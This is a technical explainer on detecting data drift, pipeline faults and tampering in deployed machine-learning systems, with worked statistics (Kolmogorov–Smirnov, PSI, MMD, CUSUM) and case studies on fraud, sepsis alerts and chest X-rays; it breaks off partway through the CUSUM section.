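# Detecting Drift, Faults and Tampering in Deployed Machine-Learning Systems, and Acting on the Alerts

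## What can go wrong after a machine-learning system is put to use, and what can be measured?

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to past examples. Before release, developers test it on examples kept out of the fitting, and the resulting scores hold for data that resemble the test set. Once the model is in use, the live data can change, the software that supplies its inputs can break, and people can try to make it give wrong answers. In each case, the model usually keeps returning answers that look normal.

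Monitoring means measuring a system while people use it. A *monitor* is a procedure that does this and raises an *alert* when the measurements meet a set condition. An alert means only that something may be wrong. If people investigate and confirm an event that caused or could have caused harm, and that needs a response, the event is an *incident*.

### A fraud classifier at work

A bank might use a model to screen card payments for fraud. The input, $x$, is a list of values describing one payment. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) used 30 raw values, such as the amount, and 13 computed ones, such as the total the card had spent in the same country over the past 24 hours. The right answer, or *label*, $y$, is either fraud or genuine. The model maps $x$ to a score, and a separate decision rule maps the score to an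 action, such as letting the payment through or sending it to an investigator.

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes five layers of control in a typical system. The payment terminal and a set of blocking rules act within milliseconds, before the payment goes through. Scoring rules and the model follow in near real time and can get the card blocked. Human investigators come last. These layers rely on ordinary software, including jobs that collect payment records and compute the summaries, servers that run the model, and configuration files that hold the thresholds. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, notes that the learned part is commonly a small fraction of the whole system and that much of the operational risk lies in the rest.

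The right answers for checking a system's predictions come late, and some never come. Nguyen and colleagues found that, in a real payment-card system, only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and only 30% within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days. Some frauds are discovered only when the cardholder complains weeks later. If the system refuses a payment, nobody may find out whether it was genuine. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats this gap as a form of censoring.

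Meanwhile the bank keeps *retraining* the model, which means refitting it to newer labelled payments. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes combining two classifiers with an adjustable weight. One is fitted to investigators' quick verdicts and the other to the delayed labels. The quick verdicts cover only payments the system had already flagged, so the model's outputs help determine its next training set. Both mistakes and attackers can influence the next version through that training set.

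### Drift

*Drift* is any change over time in the data a model meets or in how those data relate to the right answers. Write $p(x)$ for how often each kind of input occurs, $p(y)$ for how often each right answer occurs, and $p(y|x)$ for the probability of an answer given the input. The joint distribution splits in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(y|x)\,p(x) = p(x|y)\,p(y)$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) both classify drift by which factor changes and which stays put. What the bank cares about is the model's *risk*, its average error on the data it currently receives:

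$$R_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_t}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $p_t$ is the distribution at time $t$, and $\ell$ is the cost of a wrong answer.

Under *covariate shift*, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y|x)$ does not. For example, customers travel more in August, but a payment with the same features is as likely to be fraudulent as it was in May. Such a shift can still raise the model's risk. Suppose the model gets 1% of domestic payments and 5% of foreign ones wrong. Its risk is 1.4% if one payment in ten is foreign, and 3% if half are. If foreign payments stopped, the inputs would change again, but the risk would fall to 1%. Drift is therefore called *harmful shift* only when it raises the risk above a stated tolerance.

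Under *label shift*, $p(y)$ changes but $p(x|y)$ does not. For example, fraud becomes more common, but fraudulent payments look the same as before. If the rate doubles from one payment in a thousand to two, the odds of fraud double for every payment, so a payment that had a 20% chance of being fraudulent now has about a 33% chance. The model still ranks payments in the right order, but its probabilities and any threshold the bank set on them are out of date.

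*Concept drift* is a change in $p(y|x)$, so the correct answer for the same input is now different. For example, small payments at petrol stations were nearly always genuine until a gang began using them to test stolen card numbers. In the strict version of the definition, $p(x)$ does not change. A fixed model gives the same inputs the same scores, so the distribution of scores does not change either. Every statistic that the bank can compute without labels therefore stays flat while the error rate rises.

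Real cases seldom fit just one of these types. Label shift also changes $p(y|x)$, as the petrol-free example above shows, and a new wave of fraud may change all the distributions at once. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) therefore proposes defining covariate drift more loosely, as any change in $p(x)$, and calling it "pure" only when $p(y|x)$ stays the same. An analyst can then say that two kinds of drift are present together.

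### Faults and manipulation

A model's inputs can change even when nothing in the outside world has. If a currency-conversion job fails and every foreign amount arrives as zero, the input distribution $p(x)$ shifts even though customers' behavior hasn't changed. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, several of them in banking. Faulty data were the dominant kind of failure and came up in six of the seven sessions. One team took a few months to notice that its own filter was discarding a quarter of its data.

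People can also manipulate a system deliberately. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a taxonomy of attacks that supplies the standard vocabulary (NIST, 2025). *Data poisoning* is tampering with the data a model learns from, to change its behaviour. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In NIST's example, an image classifier gives the attacker's preferred answer whenever a square of white pixels appears in the picture. An attacker who plants a backdoor through the data must be able to put the trigger into the training examples and later into the live input. An *adversarial input* is made to cause a wrong or forbidden output from a model that is already running, so the attacker needs no access to training. NIST calls this kind of input an adversarial example and calls the attack evasion.

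*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) argues that, of these, evasion should worry the bank most, because outsiders generally cannot reach the training set and even many fraudsters working in parallel could hardly inject enough payments to matter among the huge number processed daily. Retraining weakens that argument, because frauds the bank misses can end up in the next training set. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated such an attack on two real bank datasets, and it worked even when the attacker knew very little about the target. The experiment does not document a real crime, but it shows that a fraudster can poison a model without touching the bank's files.

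A shift in customers' habits, a broken data feed and an attack can look much the same in the bank's statistics, but they need different remedies. Retraining on recent data is sensible after ordinary drift, but it does not repair a broken feed, and it makes matters worse if an attacker has tampered with that data.

### Why ordinary software monitoring misses these failures

Engineers have long monitored their servers for slow responses, error codes and outages. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that these measure whether a response came, not whether it was any good. Suppose the fraud model starts to score every payment as genuine. Response times stay the same and no program crashes. Customers whose cards the bank used to block by mistake stop complaining, so the system has improved by the usual measures even though it no longer detects any fraud.

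*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves large language models, separates "loud" failures from "silent" ones, which return the web's normal success code and pass every health check. *Evaluation Blindness* classes 53% of the verifiable public incidents it examined as silent. *FailureAtlas* argues that bug trackers and published post-mortems under-represent silent failures, because people can't report failures they don't notice. If so, the true share is probably above 53%.

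### What can be measured

The bank has six kinds of signal to work with, and each leaves something open.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | Missing values, broken formats, a change in $p(x)$ | Whether errors have increased |
| Outputs | At once | A jump in the share of flagged payments | Whether the customers, the data feed or the model changed |
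| Confidence | At once | Payments the model cannot classify clearly | Errors made with high confidence |
| Labels | Days to years later | The error rate itself | The present; cases that the system refused or nobody checked |
| System logs | At once | Crashes, delays, stale tables, new software versions | Whether a valid answer is a correct one |
| User reports | Irregularly | Wrong outputs that no metric covers | How common the error is; errors that suit the user |

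Teams most often monitor their models' outputs. Six of the seven groups in the study by Leest and colleagues tracked summaries of their model's predictions, and five tracked the inputs at the moment of prediction. One practitioner expected about 5% of cases to come out positive and said a jump to 20% would mean that "something is wrong with our population or something is wrong with the model". The jump alone would not show which. Naveed and colleagues make the more general point that a change in predictions does not by itself establish that performance has got worse.

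If a model's probabilities match real frequencies, the bank can use them to estimate the model's error rate without waiting for labels. For example, among a hundred payments scored as 90% likely to be genuine, about ten will be fraudulent. But concept drift destroys that match, so the method is least reliable when the bank most needs it. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), estimates made under concept drift are typically too optimistic.

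Labels eventually show whether predictions were correct, but they can take a long time to arrive. The same paper puts the wait at several days for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and years for some medical outcomes. Acting on a prediction can also hide the true outcome, so one team in the focus groups let a slice of traffic pass without acting on the predictions. Others could not do this because of regulation or the possible losses, so they relied on people. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said. That works for errors that a colleague happens to see, but a fraudster whose payment went through will not report the mistake.

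Monitors can also be wrong. A *false alarm* is an alert when nothing that matters has changed. A *missed detection* is a harmful change that sets off no alert. *Detection delay* is the time, or the number of cases, between the start of the change and the alert. Reducing one of these usually makes another worse. If the bank alerts on every small movement in the share of flagged payments, each public holiday will set off an alert. Averaging over a week would smooth out the holidays but add days to the delay. Adding monitors also adds false alarms. With 200 measurements a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the bank's staff would face an average of two a day. To reduce false alarms, one team reacted only when several signals moved together, such as the share of missing values in an input and the distribution of the scores. This made its alerts much less noisy, but such a rule will miss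 a change that shows up in only one signal.

### How mature the methods are

In March 2026 NIST published a survey of these difficulties under the number AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops from April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of an industry and research consortium. Alongside these they reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme and arrived at six categories of monitoring:

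- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operational: does it keep up a consistent service across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is it transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality?
- security: is it safe against attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and directives?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

Drift belongs under functionality and tampering under security. A broken data feed could go under functionality or operational, since the categories overlap by the report's own account. The report is mainly about generative AI and describes what practitioners find hard, based on notes rather than recordings. It does not test how well any monitor works. Its central finding is that best practices, validated methods and a common vocabulary are still at an early stage. The barriers it lists under functionality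 include the difficulty of detecting drift and the lack of good labelled data for checking a running system.

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which present a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live production. Concept drift is the least monitored property, covered by two of the 94 sources. That count somewhat understates the attention it gets, because many more sources track predictive performance, which will reveal concept drift once labels arrive.

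Attendees at the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan was for when a monitor finds an anomaly. Citing the literature, Rao and colleagues note that even "AI incident" is a fairly new term without a clear definition, which leaves people unsure what to report and to whom.

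## How can one tell that the incoming data have changed?

While a bank waits for its labels, it can compare recent inputs with *reference data* from a period when its staff knew the system worked. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, describes changes in inputs and predictions as stand-ins for performance when labels are missing.

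The basic tool is the *two-sample test*. An analyst provisionally assumes that both sets of data come from the same distribution, measures how far apart they are, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. This probability is the *p-value*. If it falls below a level chosen beforehand, commonly 5%, the difference is considered statistically significant and the monitor raises an alert.

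### Choosing the windows

Before running any test, someone has to decide which old data to compare with which new data. If the bank keeps one fixed reference, such as the month before release, slow changes will add up until a test detects them, but every Christmas will look like drift. If it compares each month with the month before, it can completely miss slow changes, such as spending that grows by 1% a month and is 13% higher after a year. Comparing December with last December accounts for seasonal changes but relies on an older reference.

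*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) points out that small windows react quickly, while large ones give more stable results. It adds that the drift one sees depends partly on where one cuts the record. In its example, the mean of a measurement climbs steadily from 0 to 10. Cutting the record in half gives two samples with means of about 2.5 and 7.5, a difference of only half the full change. A test would probably still detect the change, but the measured size is an artefact of the cut.

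Most tests also assume that the cases are independent. A test will raise too many false alarms if it counts one cardholder's forty payments on one holiday as forty separate pieces of evidence about the bank's customers.

### Testing one input at a time

For a numerical input such as the payment amount, the standard choice is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. Let $F_{\text{old}}(z)$ be the share of reference payments at or below the amount $z$, and $F_{\text{new}}(z)$ the same share among recent payments. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

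$$D = \sup_z \left|F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)\right|$$

If 60% of the old payments but 48% of the new ones were for €50 or less, the gap at €50 is 0.12, and $D$, the largest gap at any amount, is at least that. With $n$ old and $m$ new payments, a gap is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds roughly $1.36\sqrt{(n+m)/(nm)}$, which is 0.061 for a thousand payments on each side. The test needs values that have an order, so for a merchant's country or type of shop, analysts usually use a chi-squared test to compare the counts in each category.

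A fraud model with 43 inputs needs 43 such tests. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the inputs are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 89% every time the monitor runs. The usual remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. An input then triggers an alert only if its p-value is at or below 0.05/43, or about 0.0012. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less even if the inputs depend on one another. It also makes each test less sensitive. With a thousand payments on each side, the gap now has to exceed 0.086 instead of 0.061.

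The correction accounts for testing 43 inputs at once, but not for repeating the tests every day. A monitor that runs daily with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each run will still raise one on about 18 days a year.

### The population stability index

Banks had their own measure long before machine-learning monitoring became a field. Lenders use the *population stability index*, or PSI, to check whether today's loan applicants resemble the people on whose records they built a credit score. The analyst sorts the values of one input into bins and compares the share expected in each bin, $e$, with the actual share, $a$:

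$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_{\text{bins}} (a-e)\,\ln\frac{a}{e}$$

Suppose the bank divides its reference payments into four equal bins by amount and finds that recent payments have moved towards smaller amounts.

| Bin | Expected share | Actual share | $a-e$ | $\ln(a/e)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest amounts | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
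| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Largest amounts | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Sum | | | | | 0.228 |

The index is about 0.23. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so every product is positive and changes in opposite directions cannot cancel out. More than half of the total comes from the last bin, where the share fell by more than half.

Whether 0.23 counts as a large shift depends on the threshold used. Under the customary thresholds, which *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) attributes to Lewis, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 a small change and anything higher a substantial one. The shift in the table is therefore small, though monitoring teams that alert at 0.2, as some do, would get an alert. The same paper proposes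 a different measure, an average *effect size*, with a suggested threshold of 0.1. It also comes to 0.23 here, and by that threshold the change matters in practice.

The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25 have no special mathematical justification. They ignore the number of cases and bins, though both affect how large the index gets by chance. If nothing has changed and the reference sample is large, the index averages roughly $(k-1)/m$ for $k$ bins and $m$ new cases. With ten bins and 50 payments, that average is 0.18, which counts as a "small change", and chance will push the index above about 0.34 in one comparison out of twenty. With 10,000 payments, the level exceeded by chance one time in twenty is only 0.0017, so the bank could have strong evidence of a real change when the index is a fiftieth of the lower threshold. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one sample but not in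 the other, so programmers have to modify the formula.

### Testing the whole input at once

Testing each input separately can miss a change in how the inputs are related. Suppose half of all payments are foreign and half happen at night, with no link between the two. Later, all foreign payments happen at night and all domestic ones happen during the day. Both shares are still one half, so a test on either input alone cannot detect the change.

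The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares whole inputs. Gretton and colleagues introduced it for two-sample testing in 2012. Take a large family of smooth functions, each of which turns an input into a number, and find the one whose average differs most between the old data and the new. That largest difference is the MMD. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the definition for distributions $P$ and $Q$ as

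$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\le 1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[f(y)]\Big)$$

The condition $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\le 1$ limits the size of the functions, since otherwise one could make the gap as large as one liked by multiplying $f$ by a big number. Nobody has to search through the functions one by one. The family comes with a *kernel* $k$, a measure of similarity that, in the usual choice, is 1 for two identical inputs and near 0 for very different ones. With it, the square of the MMD reduces to three averages:

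$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two old inputs, and $y$ and $y'$ are two new ones. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 between two old payments, 0.58 between two new ones, and 0.50 between an old one and a new one. The squared MMD is then 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If both groups came from the same distribution, all three averages would be equal and the result would be zero, apart from sampling noise.

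A *permutation test* estimates how large the MMD could be by chance if the data had not changed. The analyst pools the old and new cases, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, computes the MMD again, and repeats this perhaps 999 times. If four of the random splits give an MMD at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1+4)/(1+999), or 0.005.

A third approach is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. Lopez-Paz and Oquab, in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), called it simple but relatively unexplored. The analyst mixes equal numbers of old and new cases, trains a classifier on half of the mixture to predict which period each case came from, and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it should get about half of them right. If it gets 550 out of 1,000 right, chance is an unlikely explanation (two-sided p-value of about 0.002),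 but a score of 55 out of 100 could easily be due to chance. A practical advantage over the MMD is that the analyst can look at the cases the classifier most confidently placed in the new period and see what is new about them.

### How well the tests work

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of detection tests that later work often cites, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton took two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects, and changed the test images in ten ways. They added noise of three strengths, rotated and shifted the pictures, and removed images of one class, among other changes, altering 10%, 50% or all of the affected data. They then drew between 10 and 10,000 images and counted how often each statistical test detected the change at the 5% significance level.

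They also varied the inputs to the tests. An image consists of hundreds or thousands of pixel values, and tests on raw pixels did poorly with small samples. The best method overall used the outputs of the classifier whose inputs were being checked. The classifier gives ten probabilities for each image, one per class, and the method applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each of the ten, with the Bonferroni correction. They had not expected this result, given how much the correction reduces the tests' ability to detect a change.

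| New images | Classifier's probabilities, one test each | Raw pixels, one test each | Raw pixels, MMD | Old-versus-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 14% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 36% | 28% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 55% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 72% | not run | 67% |

These are the shares of all simulated changes that each method found. With 100 images, even the best method missed about half of them. Large changes were much easier to find than small ones. With 200 images, the best method found 83% of the large changes and 18% of the small ones, and even 10,000 images raised the share of small changes found to only 54%. Samples this large are practical for a bank with millions of payments but not for a clinic that makes thirty scans a week.

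Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms by simulating 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features. Each day's batch came from the reference data, so every alert was false. With an alert threshold of 0.2, the PSI raised an alert on all 30 days when the batch held 50 records, on 29 days with 100, on about 12 with 150, and on none with 300 or more. Sampling noise explains the result at 50 records, but at 100 it should account for alerts on perhaps a quarter of the days. Something else must have contributed, probably rare values missing from the small batches.

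The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did far better in Singh's comparison, with false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 on average, and it detected up to 90% of the drift days when he shifted people's ages. The MMD with default settings detected almost none of them. This is plausible, because a shift in one of 14 features is easier to detect with a test on that feature alone than with a test on all the features together. Some of the other figures need caution, because Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but his tables have identical counts with and without it. Fourteen uncorrected tests should have produced an alert on about half of the days, so both sets of results probably come from corrected tests.

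All this evidence rests on changes that researchers made themselves. In real data, nobody knows exactly when the drift happened, so a test's detections can't be checked against the right answer. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) proposes a compromise in which known changes, both sudden and gradual, are planted in seven real data streams. Other researchers attach a detector to a model, let it trigger retraining, and see whether accuracy improves. Gower-Winter and colleagues object that an improvement proves little, because a detector that goes off often causes frequent retraining on fresh data, which can help whether or not anything changed. On one stream of electricity prices, a simple classifier was right 76.3% of the time by itself and 82.4% with a drift detector, but repeating the last correct answer was right 84.8% of the time.

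### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

The COVID-19 pandemic was a large, sudden change with a known date. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) followed the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that scores hospital patients for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alerts in the title are the model's own warnings about patients, so the study concerns drift in a model's outputs. For each of the 24 hospitals, which belonged to four health systems, the researchers aligned the records by the week of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

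Three weeks before that first case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients on an average day, and 953 of them, or 9%, set off an alert. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts, or 21%. The number of patients had fallen by 35%, while alerts had risen by 43%.

Part of the rise in the share was harmless, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. If none of the 3,525 absent patients would have set off an alert, the share would have risen to 14% without any change in the others. The rest of the rise came from additional alerts. The change also appeared in the share before it appeared in the number of alerts. In the first week after the first case, the share rose from 9% to 11%, while the daily number of alerts fell from 921 to 911.

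The change more than doubled the share of patients flagged, but the PSI calculated from the shares of patients with and without an alert, before and after, is about 0.10. By the customary thresholds, that is the bottom of the range for a "small change".

The University of Michigan had already switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, when nurses complained that there were too many. Two published accounts differ on how certain the cause is. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the hospital committee that made the decision. Wong and colleagues, who published four months later and shared an author with the earlier letter,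 say only that such a shift could have been the cause. They did not measure the model's accuracy, and they note that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. The figures show that the model's behaviour changed and the workload grew, but not whether its predictions got worse. In both accounts people, rather than a statistical test, raised the problem.

### Chest X-rays when COVID-19 arrived

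Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, ran statistical tests on the same kind of event. They had 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 patients, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, and a model that looked for 14 findings such as pneumonia. They drew 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from a later period, with a 30-day gap between them, then repeated this while moving both periods forward in time. The gap made it less likely that the same patient would appear in both sets. A neural network reduced each image to 512 numbers, the researchers added the model's 14 outputs, and an MMD test compared the two sets.

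The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Meanwhile, the model's AUROC, a measure of its accuracy, hardly changed. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with a finding above a random patient without it, averaged here over the findings.

Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. The same results could also mean that the drift was harmless and the alert unnecessary. The data cannot show which conclusion is right, because the score could have missed a real decline in performance. The list of 14 findings used for scoring predates the pandemic, so failing to recognise the new disease could not lower the model's score. The labels treated as correct answers came from a program that read the radiologists' reports, and drift could have affected that program too. Averaging can also hide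 changes in individual findings. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites in another experiment, the overall scores moved by less than 3%, while the scores for some individual findings moved more.

To find out how large a change must be for the test to detect it, they also replaced part of the newer sample with patients from one group. With 4,000 images on each side, the test detected the change when 5% of the sample was replaced with patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65, 30% had to be replaced. Younger patients made up 6% of the population, so the first change nearly doubled their share, while the second raised the share of older patients from 62% to about 73%. Rarity cannot fully explain the difference, because inpatients were three times as common as outpatients, yet the test was better at detecting an increase in inpatients. The researchers could not say why,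 and they worry that such monitors protect some groups of patients less well than others.

Sample size mattered as much here as in the laboratory comparisons. With 4,000 images, the test detected an excess of men once it reached 40% of the sample, but with 500 images it never did. The COVID-19 comparison used 500 images in each group, so the pandemic must have changed the images much more than an excess of men would. A large radiology department takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

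### Significant changes that do no harm

These tests can miss important changes when samples are small and flag trivial ones when samples are large. The second fault is more serious for a system that handles millions of cases. No two months are exactly alike, and a good test will find any difference, however small, if the sample is large enough. The smallest gap between two cumulative distributions that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flags falls from about six percentage points with a thousand cases in each sample to about 0.6 with a hundred thousand.

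du Pisanie and colleagues give an example from lending. A bank built its credit score on 100,000 customers, half of them men. In a later sample of the same size, 50.5% are men. The p-value is 0.15%, so the test rejects stability at any usual level, over a difference that no banker would care about. (They treat the original 50% as exact. Allowing for chance in both samples raises the p-value to about 2.5%, which is still significant.) The PSI for this change is 0.0001 and their effect size is 0.01, both far below any threshold. Fixed thresholds on the size of a change, for all their arbitrariness, at least do not tighten as the data pile up.

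A large change can also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their tests easily detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. The tests even raised an alert on the original split of the handwritten digits into training and test images, which everyone had assumed was random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the effect on accuracy was negligible.

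Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, changed the internal numbers of a chest X-ray classifier without changing its outputs. The classifier's last step turns 1,024 internal numbers into 18 outputs by taking weighted sums, and many combinations of changes to the 1,024 numbers cancel out in all 18 sums. The researchers added six versions of such changes, and the outputs stayed the same to thirteen decimal places. An MMD test on a summary of the internal numbers raised an alert for all six versions, while the same test on five of the outputs raised none.

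Monitoring outputs alone can miss changes that a test on a network's internal numbers detects. When the same team altered real X-rays, for example by blurring or dimming them, the internal test detected 97% of the changes and the output test 52%. Some of the changes that the output test missed may matter to a doctor. In a further experiment with two other networks, the team deliberately shifted the outputs, and the output test detected all four of the larger shifts while the internal test detected none. The image changes were artificial, and the two main classifiers were less accurate than the team had required in advance, but the better networks in the further experiment gave the same separation between the tests.

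Several methods address this weakness. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) weights the drift in each input by how much the model relies on that input, so changes in a column the model barely uses count for little. Equivalence tests, which *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops for the MMD, start from the assumption that the two distributions differ by more than a stated margin, and the analyst declares them similar only when the data rule that out. More data then make it easier to confirm that a tiny difference falls within the margin. Someone still has to choose the margin, and a margin in units of MMD is a poor guide to how many more frauds will get through. Other methods, such as the one in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), try to detect only the shifts that make a model worse.

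None of these repairs helps with pure concept drift, which leaves the inputs unchanged. Comparing inputs also cannot distinguish a change in customers from a change in measurement. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit score that counts how often lenders have looked up a customer's record. If a new lender looks up every customer for a marketing campaign, they all appear riskier even though none of them has changed.

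An input alert is still useful as a reason to collect labels. Suppose a hospital checks its model each month on 90 men and 10 women, because nine in ten of its patients are men. The model is wrong for 8% of the men and 20% of the women, so the monthly check gives an error rate of 9.2%. If the proportions of male and female patients reverse and nobody changes the sample, the check will still give 9.2% while the true rate is 18.8%. Counting the men and women among current patients would show that the sample no longer matches them. Kore and colleagues use a similar case to argue for monitoring inputs even where labels are available.

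## How soon can a monitor notice that errors have increased, and how many false alarms does that cost?

If labels arrive promptly, a bank can count its model's mistakes instead of guessing at harm from changes in the inputs. Suppose investigators check a random sample of 200 payments a day, and the model usually gets 5% of them wrong, or ten. One day they find 14 mistakes. Chance alone produces a count that high on roughly one day in eight, so one such day is weak evidence that the model has got worse. The bank can wait for more evidence to avoid false alarms, but if the model really has got worse, it will go on making extra mistakes in the meantime.

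### Why a daily significance test fails

The obvious procedure is to run a significance test every day at the 5% level. If the model never changes and each day's sample is independent of the others, the first false alarm comes after 20 days on average, and the chance of at least one within 30 days is 79%. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) points out that independent tests repeated indefinitely are certain to raise a false alarm eventually. If one day's result depends on another's, the average wait could be shorter than 20 days, but an inequality in *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) guarantees that it is at least about ten days.

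Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest day's, slows the build-up of false alarms but does not stop it. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls repeatedly checking until a result is significant "peeking". *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 200 tosses of a fair coin and tested it for fairness after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. Each test had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a fair coin. In 16.5% of 10,000 repetitions, at least one of the five tests did so. *Near-Optimal Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations* (2022) credits Armitage and colleagues with describing the problem in 1969.

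The Bonferroni correction is poorly suited to monitoring. It divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, but a monitor that runs indefinitely has no fixed number of tests. Tests on overlapping data are also correlated, which makes the correction too strict. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, faced both problems with smartphone data that psychiatric staff might use to spot a change in a patient's behaviour. Their monitor checks the past week's data every day. In simulations of a 14-day period, an unadjusted 5% test raised far more false alarms than they wanted, while Bonferroni raised fewer than they allowed and missed more of the real changes.

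One way to limit false alarms is to simulate a thousand stretches of data in which nothing changes, record the smallest p-value in each, and set the cutoff so that only 10% of these values fall below it. This works if someone can simulate realistic data. The cutoff limits false alarms only over the length of one stretch, so a monitor with a 10% chance of a false alarm per fortnight will still raise two or three a year on average.

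### CUSUM

The standard remedy is older. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which replaces the series of separate tests with one running score. Let $z_t$ be 1 if prediction number $t$ was a mistake and 0 if it was correct. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of $z$ while the model works and $p_1$ the distribution after the change the bank wants to catch. The score starts at zero and changes with every label:

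$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{p_1(z_t)}{p_0(z_t)}\right)$$

The monitor raises an alert when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. The logarithm, called the *log-likelihood ratio*, is positive if the new label is more probable after the change than before, and negative if the label is less probable.

Suppose the bank wants to catch a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%. A mistake then adds $\ln(0.08/0.05)=0.470$ to the score and a correct answer subtracts 0.032, so about 15 correct answers cancel one mistake. At an error rate of 5% there are 19 correct answers for each mistake, so the score keeps falling back to zero, but at 8% there are only 11 or 12, so it climbs. Without the floor at zero, a year at the 5% error rate would build up a large negative score, and the model could then make many mistakes before the monitor reacted.

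A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer wait. The usual measure of false alarms is the *average run length*, the mean number of observations before a monitor raises a false alarm. It grows exponentially with the threshold, roughly as $e^b$, while the delay after a real change grows only in proportion to $b$, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) sets out. The rate at which the score climbs after the change is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two distributions:

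$$D=0.08\ln\frac{0.08}{0.05}+0.92\ln\frac{0.92}{0.95}\approx 0.0081$$

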